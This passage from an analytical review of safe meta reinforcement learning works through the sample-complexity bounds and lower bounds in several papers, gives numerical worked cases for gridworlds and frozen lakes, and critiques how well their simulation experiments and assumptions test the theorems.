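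A small change would make this faster, according to a calculation that is not in the paper. Training gives the safe policy's margin to within Lr, so the agent need not rely on only half of it. It could start at α = 1/11 and double the odds, α/(1 − α), each time, which would take α past 0.99 at the eleventh increase instead of the twentieth.

### The number of test samples

Theorem 4.2 combines these results. If (8L + 18)r ≤ ξ, then with probability at least 1 − 26δ − 9δ log C, every policy the agent runs is safe and its regret over K attempts is at most of order

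√(CK)/((1 − γ)²ξ) + rK/((1 − γ)³ξ).

The right-hand term grows in proportion to K because even the best stored policy comes from a slightly different task. The probability is also taken over the draw of the task, so for a rare task far from all the reference tasks, the theorem guarantees nothing, not even that the first attempt with the "safe" policy is safe.

To come within ε of the best reward, the agent can use a radius of r = ξε(1 − γ)³, which reduces the right-hand term to ε per attempt. The other term falls to ε per attempt after C/(ξ²ε²(1 − γ)⁴) attempts. Each attempt lasts about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so the total number of steps is of order

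C/(ξ²ε²(1 − γ)⁵).

This is Corollary 4.3, up to logarithmic factors. The bound does not include the number of states or actions, so it also covers tasks with continuous states.

C depends on the radius r, and therefore on ε, ξ and γ, so the formula's explicit terms show only part of how the total depends on them. For a Gaussian family with one parameter, C is proportional to 1/r, and the total grows as 1/ε³. With two parameters, the total grows as 1/ε⁴.

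Ni and Kamgarpour also analyse a version that runs each candidate directly, without mixing. Its leading regret term is √(CK)/(1 − γ), which is ξ(1 − γ) times the corresponding term with mixing. With ξ = 1 and γ = 0.9, mixing needs 100 times as many attempts to reach the same average for this term. However, mixing avoids the direct version's constraint violation, and the bound on that total violation also includes a term of order √(CK)/(1 − γ).

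### Why a small margin is expensive

The same factor of 1/(ξ²(1 − γ)²) appears in the theory of single tasks. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, study an agent that can sample any state and action in a simulator. Under relaxed feasibility, which allows a violation of up to ε, the agent needs on the order of |S||A|/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, as many as without a constraint. Under strict feasibility, it needs on the order of |S||A|/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ξ²), where ξ is the largest margin of any policy. They prove that no method can do better than this in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) has upper bounds for undiscounted tasks, where the relaxed and strict cases also differ by a factor of 1/ξ².

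An example from Vaswani and colleagues shows why extra samples are needed. One action earns 1/(1 − γ) and exceeds the threshold by ξ, while a second earns nothing and stays below the threshold by ξ. The best policy chooses each half the time. If the agent underestimates the second action's margin by a small amount e, it has to choose that action with probability about 1/2 + e/(4ξ), and so loses about e/(4ξ(1 − γ)) of reward.

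For γ = 0.9 and ξ = 1, keeping this loss below 0.1 requires measuring the cost to within 0.04. For ξ = 0.1, the cost must be measured to within 0.004, which takes 100 times as many samples. An agent that may slightly exceed the threshold does not need these extra samples, because it does not have to compensate for every possible error in its cost estimate.

### The matching lower bound

Ni and Kamgarpour adapt the hard single-task example of Vaswani and colleagues to a family of tasks. A tree of corridors leads from the starting state to many branches. Each branch has a state near its end where the agent stays with probability close to 1 and otherwise moves on. In the base task, one branch has a slightly higher probability of staying than the rest, which makes it the best. Each alternative task is identical except that a different branch has an even higher probability of staying than that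 one.

The differences are of order ξε(1 − γ)³, and the probability of moving on is about 1 − γ. To detect a difference Δ in such a probability, the agent needs about (1 − γ)/Δ² samples, which here is

1/(ξ²ε²(1 − γ)⁵).

Samples from one branch provide no information about the others, so an agent in the base task has to rule out the alternatives one at a time. The total number of samples is the number needed to do this multiplied by the number of tasks, which equals C because the tasks are far enough apart that each needs its own reference task.

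Theorem 5.1 gives the same expression as Corollary 4.3, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem holds even if the agent knows the complete list of possible tasks and can sample any state and action. More training would not help, because the agent already knows everything that training could reveal.

In their ICML 2026 summary, Ni and Kamgarpour describe their guarantees as essentially the best achievable, which is true for the family they construct but not for every distribution. Their construction has about six states for every task, so C is always smaller than the number of states. A small environment can have far more reference tasks than states, and an agent may then do better by ignoring its training and learning from scratch.

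### A worked case

The following example is not in the paper, but it uses the 49 states, four actions and γ = 0.9 of Ni and Kamgarpour's gridworld experiment. Let ξ = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.0006. Rewards can add up to 10, so the agent's tolerance ε is 1% of the largest possible total. The tasks differ in one or two Gaussian parameters with σ = 0.03, and changing a parameter by some amount moves the task by the same amount. The sample bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors.

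The radius is ξε(1 − γ)³ = 0.0001. With one parameter,

C ≈ σ√(log(1/δ))/r = 0.03 × 2.72/0.0001 ≈ 800.

A direct count gives a similar number. An interval that contains all but 0.06% of the distribution is 0.206 wide, and each reference task covers a width of 0.0002, so about 1,030 reference tasks are enough. With two parameters, the formula for the Gaussian gives 2σ² log(1/δ)/r², or about 1.3 million.

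Ni and Kamgarpour quote a bound of |S|²|A|/(ξ²ε²(1 − γ)⁶) for the best model-based method that explores safely without training. All the bounds share the factor 1/(ξ²ε²(1 − γ)⁵), which is 10 million here.

| Method | Remaining factor | Steps on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Training, one task parameter | C ≈ 800 | 8 billion |
| Training, two task parameters | C ≈ 1.3 million | 13 trillion |
| No training | \|S\|²\|A\|/(1 − γ) ≈ 96,000 | 960 billion |

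Training reduces the bound by a factor of about 120 with one parameter, but makes it about 14 times larger with two. Even the smallest bound, 8 billion steps, is impractical on a real robot because it would take 25 years at ten steps per second. The comparison shows when training lowers the bound, but it does not predict how long learning takes.

The omitted constants matter too. With r = 0.0001, the best stored policy is guaranteed to lose at most 0.84 of reward, not 0.1. Guaranteeing 0.1 requires a radius about eight times smaller, which raises C to about 6,800 with one parameter. That is still well below 96,000, although the single-task bound also omits constants.

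The advantage of training disappears when the required accuracy is high enough. With one parameter, C is proportional to 1/ε, while the factor for learning without training stays at 96,000. The two are equal at ε ≈ 0.00085, and below that the agent does better without its reference tasks. This agrees with Ye and colleagues' result that the benefit of training fades as an agent learns more about its own task.

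In training, the agent also has to sample on the order of C/δ² tasks, or about two billion with one parameter. The theorem then holds with probability 1 − 26δ − 9δ log C ≈ 95%. Including the constants from the proof, the bound is about 3.5 trillion tasks. The agent has to solve at most about 12,000 of them, but the selection step compares every pair of sampled tasks.

Much of this seems avoidable. The proof estimates the share of uncovered tasks to within δ, using an inequality that gives the same bound for every share, although a share near zero takes far fewer samples to estimate. A standard inequality for small probabilities would reduce C/δ² to C/δ, or about 1.3 million tasks, again ignoring constants and logarithms. If the designer knows the parameter and its distribution, a grid of about 1,030 values covers the tasks without sampling.

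### When the tasks have more structure

The lower bound comes from tasks that the agent can only rule out one at a time, whereas in many families a single observation rules out many tasks. *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti and Tamar, 2024) studies this for unconstrained tasks, assuming the agent knows all n possible tasks exactly. It begins with a *separation* condition, under which any two tasks have next-state distributions that differ by at least λ for some state and action.

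An algorithm by Chen and colleagues uses these differences to eliminate tasks in pairwise comparisons, and then runs the best policy for the one that remains. Its regret grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes, but in proportion to n². Mutti and Tamar prove that under separation alone, any method with logarithmic regret has to pay at least a factor of n. They then give three kinds of structure that reduce the cost:

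- **Clusters:** The agent first finds the right group of tasks and then the right task within it. A film recommender could first identify the genre a user likes, for example. With k groups of at most m tasks, n² becomes k² + m².
- **A tree:** Some easily reached state and action always splits the remaining tasks into two sizeable parts. The factor is then the depth of the tree, which is of order log n.
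- **Revealing policies:** A few policies collect the data that distinguish all the tasks, as a robot on dark terrain might light a torch before choosing a direction. The factor is the number of such policies.

For 800 tasks, the n² term is 640,000. Grouping the tasks into 25 clusters of 32 reduces it to 1,649, and using a tree that halves the candidates at each step reduces it to about 10.

These bounds also contain a factor of 1/λ⁴, so they are useful only when the tasks are clearly different. Neighboring reference tasks in the one-parameter case above have λ ≈ 0.0004, which makes this factor about 4 × 10¹³.

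Ni and Kamgarpour suggest, as future work, using such structure in the constrained setting. One obstacle is that the most informative action may be dangerous, such as stepping onto a tile to see whether it is a hole. A revealing policy helps most when it is safe, such as using the torch.

### Two measures of task similarity

For the same family of tasks, the covering number C can be large while the task similarity D² of Khattar and colleagues is small, or the reverse. D² compares the tasks' optimal policies with one shared policy, while C compares whole tasks, including their rewards, costs and transition probabilities.

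Suppose a robot's tasks differ only in friction and one policy is optimal for all of them. Then D² is zero, and a learned initial policy is already the right one. C may still be in the hundreds, because expected cost varies with friction and the agent needs accurate cost predictions to decide how fast it can raise α. In the earlier one-state example with an even split between "right" and "down", D² is at its maximum, 0.693. But if there are only two different tasks, C is 2, so the agent has at most two stored policies to test.

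The two measures also treat rare tasks differently. D² averages over every task, while C leaves out a share δ of the distribution. In the worked case, C leaves out up to six tasks in 10,000, and their rarity doesn't limit how different or dangerous they may be.

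## What the simulation experiments test

The papers that prove the main theorems also report simulations, which show that some starting policies and adaptation rules work better than others on small problems. The simulations give little evidence about the rates in the theorems, because the runs are short and don't measure the quantities in the bounds.

### Starting policies on four problems

Khattar and colleagues tested their algorithm, Meta-SRL, on four simulated problems with constraints. In each one, the agent faced a sequence of tasks. They then plotted its reward and cost over a few CRPO updates on a test task, running each method ten times.

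| Problem | Tasks | Updates on the test task | Tasks with high similarity | Tasks with low similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | 10 | 8, with 5 attempts each | Grids that differ from a shared one by a single tile | Random grids, with a chance of ice between 0.3 and 0.7 per tile |
| Acrobot, a two-link pendulum | 50 | 5 | Noise of variance 0.1 in the masses and centers of gravity | Noise of variance 0.3 |
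| Half-cheetah | 100 | 10 | Target speeds from 0.35 to 0.65 m/s | Target speeds from 0 to 1 m/s |
| Humanoid, a walking robot | 250 | 10 | Directions within 45° of straight ahead | The same range, as printed |

All the methods ran CRPO on the test task, but from different initial policies. Meta-SRL's competitors were:

- a random policy;
- a *pre-trained* policy, learned on one other task;
- a *simple average* of policies that the agent had learned on earlier tasks, each time from a random start;
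- a *running average*, where each task starts from the average of the policies learned so far.

When tasks had low similarity, Meta-SRL did best. On the lake, it reached higher rewards and lower costs sooner than the others, and the running average did poorly. On the acrobot and the half-cheetah, the pre-trained policy earned high rewards but did not meet the constraints in the few updates available, while Meta-SRL met them.

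When tasks were similar, two much simpler methods, the pre-trained policy and the running average, were competitive with Meta-SRL on the lake and the acrobot, with almost no constraint violations. On the half-cheetah, the pre-trained policy again did well, but the average did poorly. Khattar and colleagues suggest that policies learned separately interfere with each other when averaged.

Copying works on similar lakes because the changed tile is often off the old route. Suppose the ice is not slippery and the best route on the shared grid takes six moves, the fewest possible. That route crosses five of the 14 tiles other than the start and goal. If the changed tile is equally likely to be any of the 14, the old route is still optimal in 9 of the 14 cases, or 64%.

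Weighting past policies by how often they visit each tile should help when the lakes are dissimilar. Suppose one past policy often visits a tile and goes right from it with probability 0.9, while another never reaches the tile and still chooses all four directions equally there. The plain average goes right with probability 0.575, while the visit-weighted average goes right with probability 0.9. If right is also the best direction on the new lake, the divergence on that tile is 0.55 for the plain average and 0.11 for the weighted one.

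The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the visit weights, though, because Meta-SRL also adapts its learning rate from task to task. Khattar and colleagues credit both features for Meta-SRL outperforming the running average. Testing a version with visit weights and a fixed learning rate would have separated their effects.

### How much the tasks demanded

The half-cheetah's reward falls as the gap between its speed and the target speed grows. A cheetah that never adapts and always runs at 0.5 m/s misses the target by only 0.075 m/s on average when tasks are similar, and by 0.25 m/s when they are not.

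The humanoid's reward is proportional to its speed in the required direction. If it always walks straight ahead, it earns on average

sin(π/4)/(π/4) ≈ 90%

of what it would earn by walking equally fast in the right direction. Possible directions extend to 90° on either side, and over that full range the figure would be 64%. The low-similarity condition was probably meant to use a wider range than the one printed. As printed, the two humanoid experiments do not compare different levels of similarity. The description of the high-similarity results is also contradictory, since it has the pre-trained policy both performing well and failing to learn to earn reward.

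For the half-cheetah and the humanoid, the cost function is the same in every task, and only the target speed or direction changes. The half-cheetah must keep its head near a set height, and the humanoid must keep four arm angles near 45°, with deviations totaling at most 4 radians. An agent can therefore learn most of what it needs to know about safety once and reuse it. The lake and the acrobot are harder tests of safe adaptation because new holes or new masses change which behavior is safe.

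When each lake tile is ice with probability 0.3, both tiles next to the start are holes in 49% of random grids. Unless the generator discards such grids, many of the dissimilar lakes have no route to the goal, and the best a robot can do on them is avoid falling.

### Safe exploration in a noisy gridworld

Ni and Kamgarpour used a 7×7 grid in which a robot receives a reward of 10 per step after reaching the goal and incurs a cost of 10 for entering an unsafe cell. At noise level i, the robot makes the intended move with probability 1 − i and otherwise moves at random. Its expected discounted cost must be at most 1.5, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Entering an unsafe cell after three earlier moves adds 10 × 0.9³ ≈ 7.3 to the discounted cost, so the limit allows one such entry in about a fifth of attempts.

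The tasks differ only in their noise level. When the noise is low, the best route runs along the fourth column, between unsafe cells in the third and fifth columns. When it is higher, a longer route along the edge of the grid is better. The noise levels come from a normal distribution with mean 0.3, cut off at 0 and 0.5.

To get a policy that is safe on every task, Ni and Kamgarpour used the optimal policy for the noisiest task, i = 0.5. They argue that any policy that is safe at this noise level is also safe at lower ones. This is not true of every policy, since one that steers the robot toward an unsafe cell gets it there more reliably when there is less noise. The claim is plausible for policies under which the robot enters unsafe cells only by accident. They could have checked it exactly, because they know the model and solve each reference task with a linear program.

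The theorem also requires a positive safety margin on every reference task. An optimal policy may use all of the cost allowance on its own task, which would leave no margin at i = 0.5. But if the distribution's second parameter, 0.03, is its standard deviation, 95% of tasks have noise levels between 0.24 and 0.36, and a policy designed for 0.5 is likely to have some margin on nearly all of them.

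On ten test tasks, all the methods stayed within the cost limit. The new method had about half the reward regret of the best of its three competitors:

- Safe Meta-RL, the method of Xu and Zhu;
- DOPE+, which learns a model of the task and has no training phase;
- LB-SGD, which estimates policy gradients directly and has no training phase either.

Ten safe tasks are weak evidence about the whole task distribution. Even if 26% of tasks led to a violation, ten randomly drawn tasks would all be safe about 5% of the time.

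All four methods started from the same safe policy. This is fair to the two methods without a training phase, which would otherwise have had no such policy. But it means that Safe Meta-RL did not start from its own meta-policy, which is trained for high reward after adaptation. The experiment therefore compares how the methods update a given safe policy and does not show which complete method is better.

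The agent also probably didn't follow the theorem's schedule. If we divide all costs by 10 to fit the theorem's scale, the limit becomes 0.15, so no policy can have a margin above that. For a run of four million attempts and δ = 0.0006, the formula given earlier then requires about 3.4 million attempts with the safe policy before the candidate gets any weight. Unless the experiment ran about that long, its settings were less cautious than those in the proof.

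### The highest cost on any test task

Xu and Zhu tested their method on six problems. Three require a robot to move in a certain way (Half-Cheetah, Humanoid and Hopper), and three require it to avoid collisions (Car-Circle, Point-Button and Point-Circle). They compared the method with Meta-CPO, a version of MAML that subtracts a penalty for cost, and Meta-CRPO, which is based on CRPO.

For Half-Cheetah and Point-Circle, Xu and Zhu plot the average reward and the highest cost across all test tasks over 15 adaptation steps. The highest cost is the right quantity for testing a theorem that guarantees safety on every task. They report better rewards than the other methods, strict compliance with the constraints, and up to 70% faster training and 50% faster testing. These speeds measure computation, not how many interactions the agent needs on a new task, which matters more when the interactions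 are risky.

The experiments again probably use larger steps than the proof allows. With the constants from the proof, 15 updates on the frozen lake could raise the probability of a direction from 0.25 to at most 0.27. With continuous states, the proof would require even smaller steps. Any clear improvement within 15 updates therefore has to come from larger steps. Safety on the test tasks is then an empirical result, which suggests that the method is safe under less restrictive conditions than the proof requires.

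*All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning* also has experiments on the frozen lake, the acrobot and the half-cheetah, and adds the Hopper, a one-legged robot. According to its abstract, the comparison methods include Meta-SRL and variants of both FTML, which fits a starting point to all the tasks so far, and SAILR, which overrides actions that look too risky. The abstract gives no figures for reward or violation.

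Any such comparison must account for the information available to each method. If only the masked method is given advance information about which actions are unsafe, fewer falls reflect that information rather than a better way of learning across tasks. SAILR is a closer competitor in this respect because it also intervenes before the agent acts.

### Similarity and the number of tasks

Khattar and colleagues vary task similarity through the settings of the task generator and do not report D² or its empirical version. The settings are an imperfect substitute because changing one tile may leave the best policy unchanged or may block the only route. On the acrobot, variances of 0.1 and 0.3 correspond to standard deviations of 0.32 and 0.55, so the dissimilar tasks are less than twice as spread out as the similar ones. The effect of this difference on the tasks' optimal policies is unknown.

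D² would have been easy to calculate on the lake. A linear program with 64 variables gives a lake's optimal policy and how often that policy visits each state. The best shared initial policy is then a weighted average of the optimal policies.

Ni and Kamgarpour do not report the covering number C for their gridworld either, but we can estimate it. Changing the noise level by Δ changes the distribution of next cells by at most 0.75Δ. The theorem requires a radius r of at most ξ/(8L + 18), which is about 0.0001 for L = 190 and the largest possible margin, ξ = 0.15. Each reference task then covers a range of about 0.00026 in the noise level. If the standard deviation is 0.03, about 450 reference tasks cover 95% of the distribution. Solving 450 linear programs of this size is not difficult, so they could have used the coverage that the theorem requires and tested how regret depends on C.

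The experiments also do not isolate the effect of the number of tasks. Khattar and colleagues use between 10 and 250 tasks, but the number differs for each problem, so the results do not show how much additional tasks help. Xu and Zhu plot reward and cost against the number of meta-training iterations, up to 300 on Half-Cheetah and 500 on Point-Circle. This comes closer to measuring the effect of more tasks, but each iteration is an optimization step over a task distribution, not an additional task in a sequence.

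The learning curves of Khattar and colleagues also differ from the TAOG and the TACV, because they plot reward and cost at each update on a test task only. They therefore show more about violations during learning but do not show how often earlier tasks ended in a violation.

### The bound on a lake after eight updates

Lemma 1 can be compared with the lake experiment directly. The following calculation is not in the paper. It assumes γ = 0.9 and D² = 0.1, and it leaves out the term that shrinks with the number of tasks. With 16 states, 4 actions and M = 8, each of the two terms in the earlier derivation is 80, so the bound is

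√( 32 × 64 × 0.1 / (0.001 × 8) ) = 160.

The smaller constant in the published proof gives a bound of 80. Both values are far above 10, the most any policy could earn, so neither rules out any result. The bound falls to 1 only after about 205,000 updates, or 51,000 with the published constant.

Including the omitted term would make things worse. By the earlier calculation, even the meta-learner with logarithmic regret has no guaranteed advantage over a uniform start in the first hundred lakes, although Khattar and colleagues observed a benefit after ten.

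The bound corresponds to a learning rate of about 0.0003. On a lake where the robot earns a reward of at most 1 per attempt, eight updates at this rate can raise the probability of choosing a direction from 0.25 to at most 0.255. A robot that visibly improves in eight updates must be using a much higher rate, outside the range where the lemma is useful.

One might suspect that loose constants are to blame. The sharper single-task argument given earlier reduces the bound from 160 to 7.9. It improves further if we use the fact that the robot reaches the goal or falls at most once per attempt. Action values are then at most 1 instead of 10, the overshoot term becomes 12.5α, and the bound is

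√(5/M) ≈ 0.79 for M = 8.

No result after eight updates could contradict even this version of the theorem. Reaching the goal on the sixth move is worth 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, so a robot that never reaches it loses less than the 0.79 the bound allows. The bound also allows an expected safety cost of 0.3 + 0.79 = 1.09, but a robot that falls in every attempt has a cost of at most 1.

All of these figures assume an exact critic. In the experiment, there were five attempts per update. If the critic used only these attempts, at about six moves each, it had about 30 observations to estimate 64 action values for reward and 64 for cost. The cost test would also be unreliable, because a policy that falls half the time has a 19% chance of falling at most once in five attempts, which would pass a threshold of 0.3.

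The experiments support the choice of starting policy, especially for dissimilar tasks, but they do not test the predicted dependence on M, T or D².

A direct test on the lake would take little compute, since the sharper bound falls to 0.1 after 500 updates. The critic could be exact because the transition probabilities are known. One could build sets of lakes with known values of D² and vary M and T separately. If the performance gap behaves like the bound, reducing D² from 0.4 to 0.1 should halve the gap, provided that the learning rate changes accordingly.

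Such a test would need more data than the published plots contain. Each point on the lake's curves averages ten runs of five attempts. If the true probability of falling is 0.3, the average of 50 attempts has a standard error of 0.065 from sampling alone. A drop in the probability of falling from 0.40 to 0.35 would halve the excess over the threshold. Detecting that drop at about two standard errors would take roughly 750 attempts with each set of lakes, and more if the learned policies vary from run to run.

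## How far the assumptions are from real task distributions

Frozen lakes and noisy gridworlds fit the theorems because their designers built them that way. Outside the laboratory, a robot may move onto a new surface without warning or face a task that its simulator never produced. The table shows which task assumptions the main theorems use.

| Assumption | Khattar and colleagues | Xu and Zhu | Ni and Kamgarpour |
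|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks share one set of states and actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent knows when a task begins | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Costs and thresholds are known numbers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Logged data cover the returned policy | For the practical algorithm | No | No |
| One policy is safe on every task | No | Yes | Yes, with a margin |
| Test tasks come from the training distribution | No | Yes | Yes |

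The remaining assumptions depend less on the tasks. A designer can impose the lower bound on action probabilities, and definability holds for every finite task.

### One set of states and actions

Khattar and colleagues let the rewards, costs, thresholds, transition probabilities and starting states vary between tasks, but require every task to have the same states and actions. Their loss compares two policies state by state, so it can't compare policies for a 4×4 lake and a 5×5 lake, or for robot arms with six and seven joints. Assuming the same states and actions is natural when one machine does many jobs.

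The designer has to decide what belongs to the state and what belongs to the task. On the lake, the state is the robot's tile and the holes are part of the task. Suppose a camera adds the positions of the holes to the state. Each of the 14 tiles other than the start and goal can be ice or a hole, so there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 layouts and 262,144 states. A single policy is now optimal on every lake, and D² is zero.

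In the finite-state theory, this does not help the robot, because lakes with different layouts no longer share any states. With 16 states, the learning term for the visit-weighted average was 0.38 after 1,000 lakes. With 262,144 states, the same formula gives 0.38 only after about 38 million lakes. A neural network might carry experience from one layout to another, but the proofs treat every state separately.

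Tomashevskiy points out that every part of a decision process can in principle change over time, and knows of no study of that general case. Most research covers changes in the rewards, the transition probabilities or the available actions.

### Announced task boundaries

In the setting of Khattar and colleagues, the agent knows when a new task has arrived and can practice on it. In *RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021), the environment picks one of n tasks at random before each episode and does not tell the agent which. The agent has only that episode to work out which task it faces and to act on it.

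They prove that for some sets of tasks, finding a policy within ε of the best takes at least on the order of

(|S||A|/n)ⁿ/ε²

episodes. For the lake's 64 state-action pairs, the factor (64/n)ⁿ is 1,024 for two tasks, 65,536 for four and about 17 million for eight. Their hard example works like a combination lock. A wrong sequence of n actions earns nothing and gives no information, while the right sequence earns a reward of 1 in just one of the tasks. The transitions in this example are deterministic, so noise in the environment is not what makes it hard.

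The difficulty largely disappears if someone tells the agent after each episode which task it was, because the agent can then add the episode's data to the right model. For this case, Kwon and colleagues prove a regret bound under which the number of episodes needed for a given accuracy grows only in proportion to n.

The agent can also infer the task itself, but only under strict conditions. It must begin with roughly correct models of all n tasks. For every state and action, any two tasks must differ by at least δ in their probabilities of next states and rewards. Lakes that differ by one hole don't meet this requirement, because they are identical on most tiles. Episodes must also last on the order of 1/δ⁴ steps, which is 16 for δ = 0.5 and 10,000 for δ = 0.1, before constants and logarithms.

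Kwon and colleagues ran a simulation with seven tasks, 15 states and three actions. The agent that had to infer the task did as well as one that was told the task when its starting models were good, but it settled on a worse policy when they were poor.

In an appendix, Khattar and colleagues argue that the hardness result does not apply to meta-learning, because their agent is told where each task begins and can interact with it over many episodes. They are right, since such an agent can treat each task as an ordinary constrained problem, and CRPO's bound for one task does not depend on how many others there are. But this argument holds only if the agent is told when the task changes. That condition is met for a factory robot when an operator loads a new job, but not for a delivery robot that rolls from dry pavement onto ice.

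Tomashevskiy describes a setting in which the number, length and order of tasks are all unknown in advance, and the agent may get only one trajectory from each task. But CRPO's theory requires M updates per task and more than M interactions per update. Not knowing the number of tasks is a smaller problem, because the meta-learner can start with a guess, then double it and restart whenever it proves too low. This increases the regret by only a constant factor.

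An unannounced change is a more serious problem for Ni and Kamgarpour's safety proof, because their agent relies on evidence from earlier attempts at the same task. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, uses the earlier worked case with γ = 0.9, a radius of 0.0001, δ = 0.0006 and a run of a million attempts. Suppose the agent has used its final mixture 100,000 times, with costs that match its records, when a change in the environment raises the expected cost by 0.5. The algorithm compares its records with the average over all attempts with this mixture, so the old data dilute the new. It needs about 60,000 more attempts to discard the candidate, and all of them may violate the limit. Averaging over only the last 20,000 attempts would reduce the delay to about 20,000 attempts, but the proof does not cover this modified algorithm.

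### Known costs and thresholds

Every theorem assumes the agent receives a numerical cost at each step and has a numerical limit to compare it with. This is realistic for a limit on motor temperature. According to Tomashevskiy, however, designers who deploy a system in a changing environment usually know the safety constraints only partly, if at all, and the constraints for early tasks may not suit later ones. Tomashevskiy's example is a self-driving car with a limit of 40 miles per hour, chosen for its test conditions. That speed can be dangerously slow on a highway with faster traffic, and it is too fast off-road or in snow.

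One response is to let the constraint depend on context, such as road type and weather. But Tomashevskiy notes that the agent does not yet have this information while it is adjusting to a change, which is when it most needs the right limit.

If the programmed cost function understates the true cost by up to e at each step, the true expected cost can exceed the proven limit by up to e/(1 − γ). An error of 0.01 per step can add 0.1 when γ = 0.9 and 1 when γ = 0.99.

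The costs in the experiments are also only proxies for what the designer wants. Khattar and colleagues penalise the humanoid for holding its arms at the wrong angles because they want it to move smoothly and gracefully, but arms that shake slightly around the right angles would also satisfy the constraint. They also suggest applying their method to fairness constraints, but caution that violations there can mean discrimination, so early deployment may call for more pessimistic or offline methods.

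Different thresholds can also increase the number of reference tasks that Ni and Kamgarpour's agent needs. Their measure of distance between tasks has no separate term for the threshold, so a designer has to build the threshold into the cost by subtracting (1 − γ)d at each step. With γ = 0.9 and a radius of 0.0001, two otherwise identical tasks are within that radius only if their thresholds differ by at most 0.001. Khattar and colleagues' acrobot tasks vary in both their thresholds and their masses.

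### Logged data that cover the returned policy

DualDICE needs data that include every state-action pair the returned policy uses. The ratio of each pair's frequency under that policy to its frequency in the data must also stay below a fixed limit. CRPO meets this condition almost automatically, though the paper doesn't give the argument for this. The returned policy is one of the M policies that produced the log. If each contributed the same amount of data, then 1/M of the log comes from the returned policy, so no ratio can exceed M. That limit would be weak for large M, because it multiplies part of DualDICE's error. But policies from neighboring updates are similar when the learning rate is small, so the true ratios should be much lower.

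The meta-learner might not need DualDICE, since it could count visits in the data that the returned policy collected. The theory already requires more than M interactions per update, so for a fixed number of states the counting error would be about 1/√M, the same order as an error in Theorem 3.1.

Small samples are the more likely problem. On the lake, the agent made five attempts per update. If the returned policy passes over some tile in 20% of attempts, there is a 33% chance that its own five attempts all miss it. The assumption can also fail outright if the data come from another source, such as human operators who never went near a ledge that the learned policy passes.

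### Dangerous states that good policies avoid

D² weights states by how often the optimal policy visits them, so dangerous states that policy avoids have almost no weight. A learned starting policy can therefore have a very low divergence even if it cannot recover from danger. Neither Khattar and colleagues nor Ni and Kamgarpour discuss this consequence.

Suppose the ice is not slippery and the optimal policy crosses the lake in six moves. Two starting policies both follow its route with probability 0.97 at each move, and any other move takes the robot to a side tile next to a hole. From there, one policy falls into the hole with probability 0.97. The other returns to the route with probability 0.97 and falls into the hole with probability 0.01. The optimal policy never visits the side tiles, so both starting policies have the same KL₀ and the same guarantee from CRPO.

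The robot leaves the route in 1 − 0.97⁶ ≈ 17% of attempts. If we ignore repeated detours, it falls in about 16% of attempts under the policy that walks into the hole and in about 0.2% under the policy that returns to the route.

The meta-learner also learns slowly about such states. Suppose the right move off a side tile is the same on every lake, and the optimal policies spend 0.1% of their time on that tile because the ice is occasionally slippery. After 1,000 lakes, the visit-weighted average with one imaginary visit per action gives that move a probability of (1 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 40%. For a tile with 10% of the visits, the right move's probability is 101/104 ≈ 97%.

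CRPO's guarantee still holds because it concerns the returned policy, and the agent can learn to recover during its M updates, though it may have to fall several times first. In a simulator, a designer could start some attempts on dangerous tiles, so that the optimal policies have to visit them and the meta-learner gets data about recovery.

### One policy that is safe on every task

Ni and Kamgarpour's agent starts each new task with a policy that is safe on every task. Such a policy is easy to find when doing nothing is safe. A slow wheeled robot can safely stop, for example, but an aircraft cannot, and a walking robot may fall if it freezes mid-stride.

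The condition is also harder to meet than it needs to be, because the policies in the theorem choose actions from the current state alone. For example, a driver who doesn't know whether a car's brakes are strong or weak can brake gently once, notice how quickly the car slows, and then choose a suitable speed. A policy based only on the car's current position and speed can't use the result of that test, so it must always drive as if the brakes were weak.

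Kwon and colleagues cite a result that, in their setting without constraints, the best policy without memory earns at least 1/n of the reward that the best policy with memory earns on n hidden tasks. With two tasks, it could lose up to half of the reward. Adding recent observations to the state would restore the car's memory but make the state space much larger.

### How close the reference tasks have to be

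For the safe policy to keep enough of its margin, nearly every task must lie within a distance r of a reference task, where

(8L + 18)r ≤ ξ and L = 1/(1 − γ) + 2γ/(1 − γ)².

The table works this out for two discount factors.

| γ | 1/(1 − γ), roughly how many steps ahead matter | L | Largest allowed r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 190 | ξ/1,538 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 19,900 | ξ/159,218 |

At ten steps per second, the agent looks about one second ahead with γ = 0.9 and ten seconds ahead with γ = 0.99. The longer horizon seems more suitable for a robot that must avoid collisions.

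With ξ = 1 and γ = 0.9, r is about 0.00065. A lake where the robot slips with probability 0.1000 and one where it slips with probability 0.1007 are then too far apart for one to serve as a reference task for the other. A designer who wanted to check that a simulated lake matched a real one would have to measure the slip probability this precisely, though the agent doesn't have to. Reducing the standard error to r takes about 213,000 observations with γ = 0.9 and about 2.3 billion with γ = 0.99.

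This comparison somewhat overstates how much the allowed radius shrinks as γ increases, because ξ is a discounted total and can grow with γ. If the safe policy stays 0.1 below the limit at each step, ξ is 1 for γ = 0.9 and 10 for γ = 0.99, so the radius shrinks by a factor of about 10 instead of 100.

The distance is also the largest difference over all states and actions, including those that no sensible policy uses. On non-slippery ice, moving onto a tile that differs between two lakes has cost 1 on one lake and 0 on the other. Any two different lakes are therefore at distance 1, so every layout needs its own reference task.

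Fifteen reference tasks are enough for grids that differ from a shared grid in at most one tile, but nearly all of the 16,384 layouts are needed if each tile is equally likely to be ice or a hole. The corresponding factor for safe learning without training, |S|²|A|/(1 − γ), is 10,240, so training greatly improves the bounds for the similar grids but does not improve them for the random ones.

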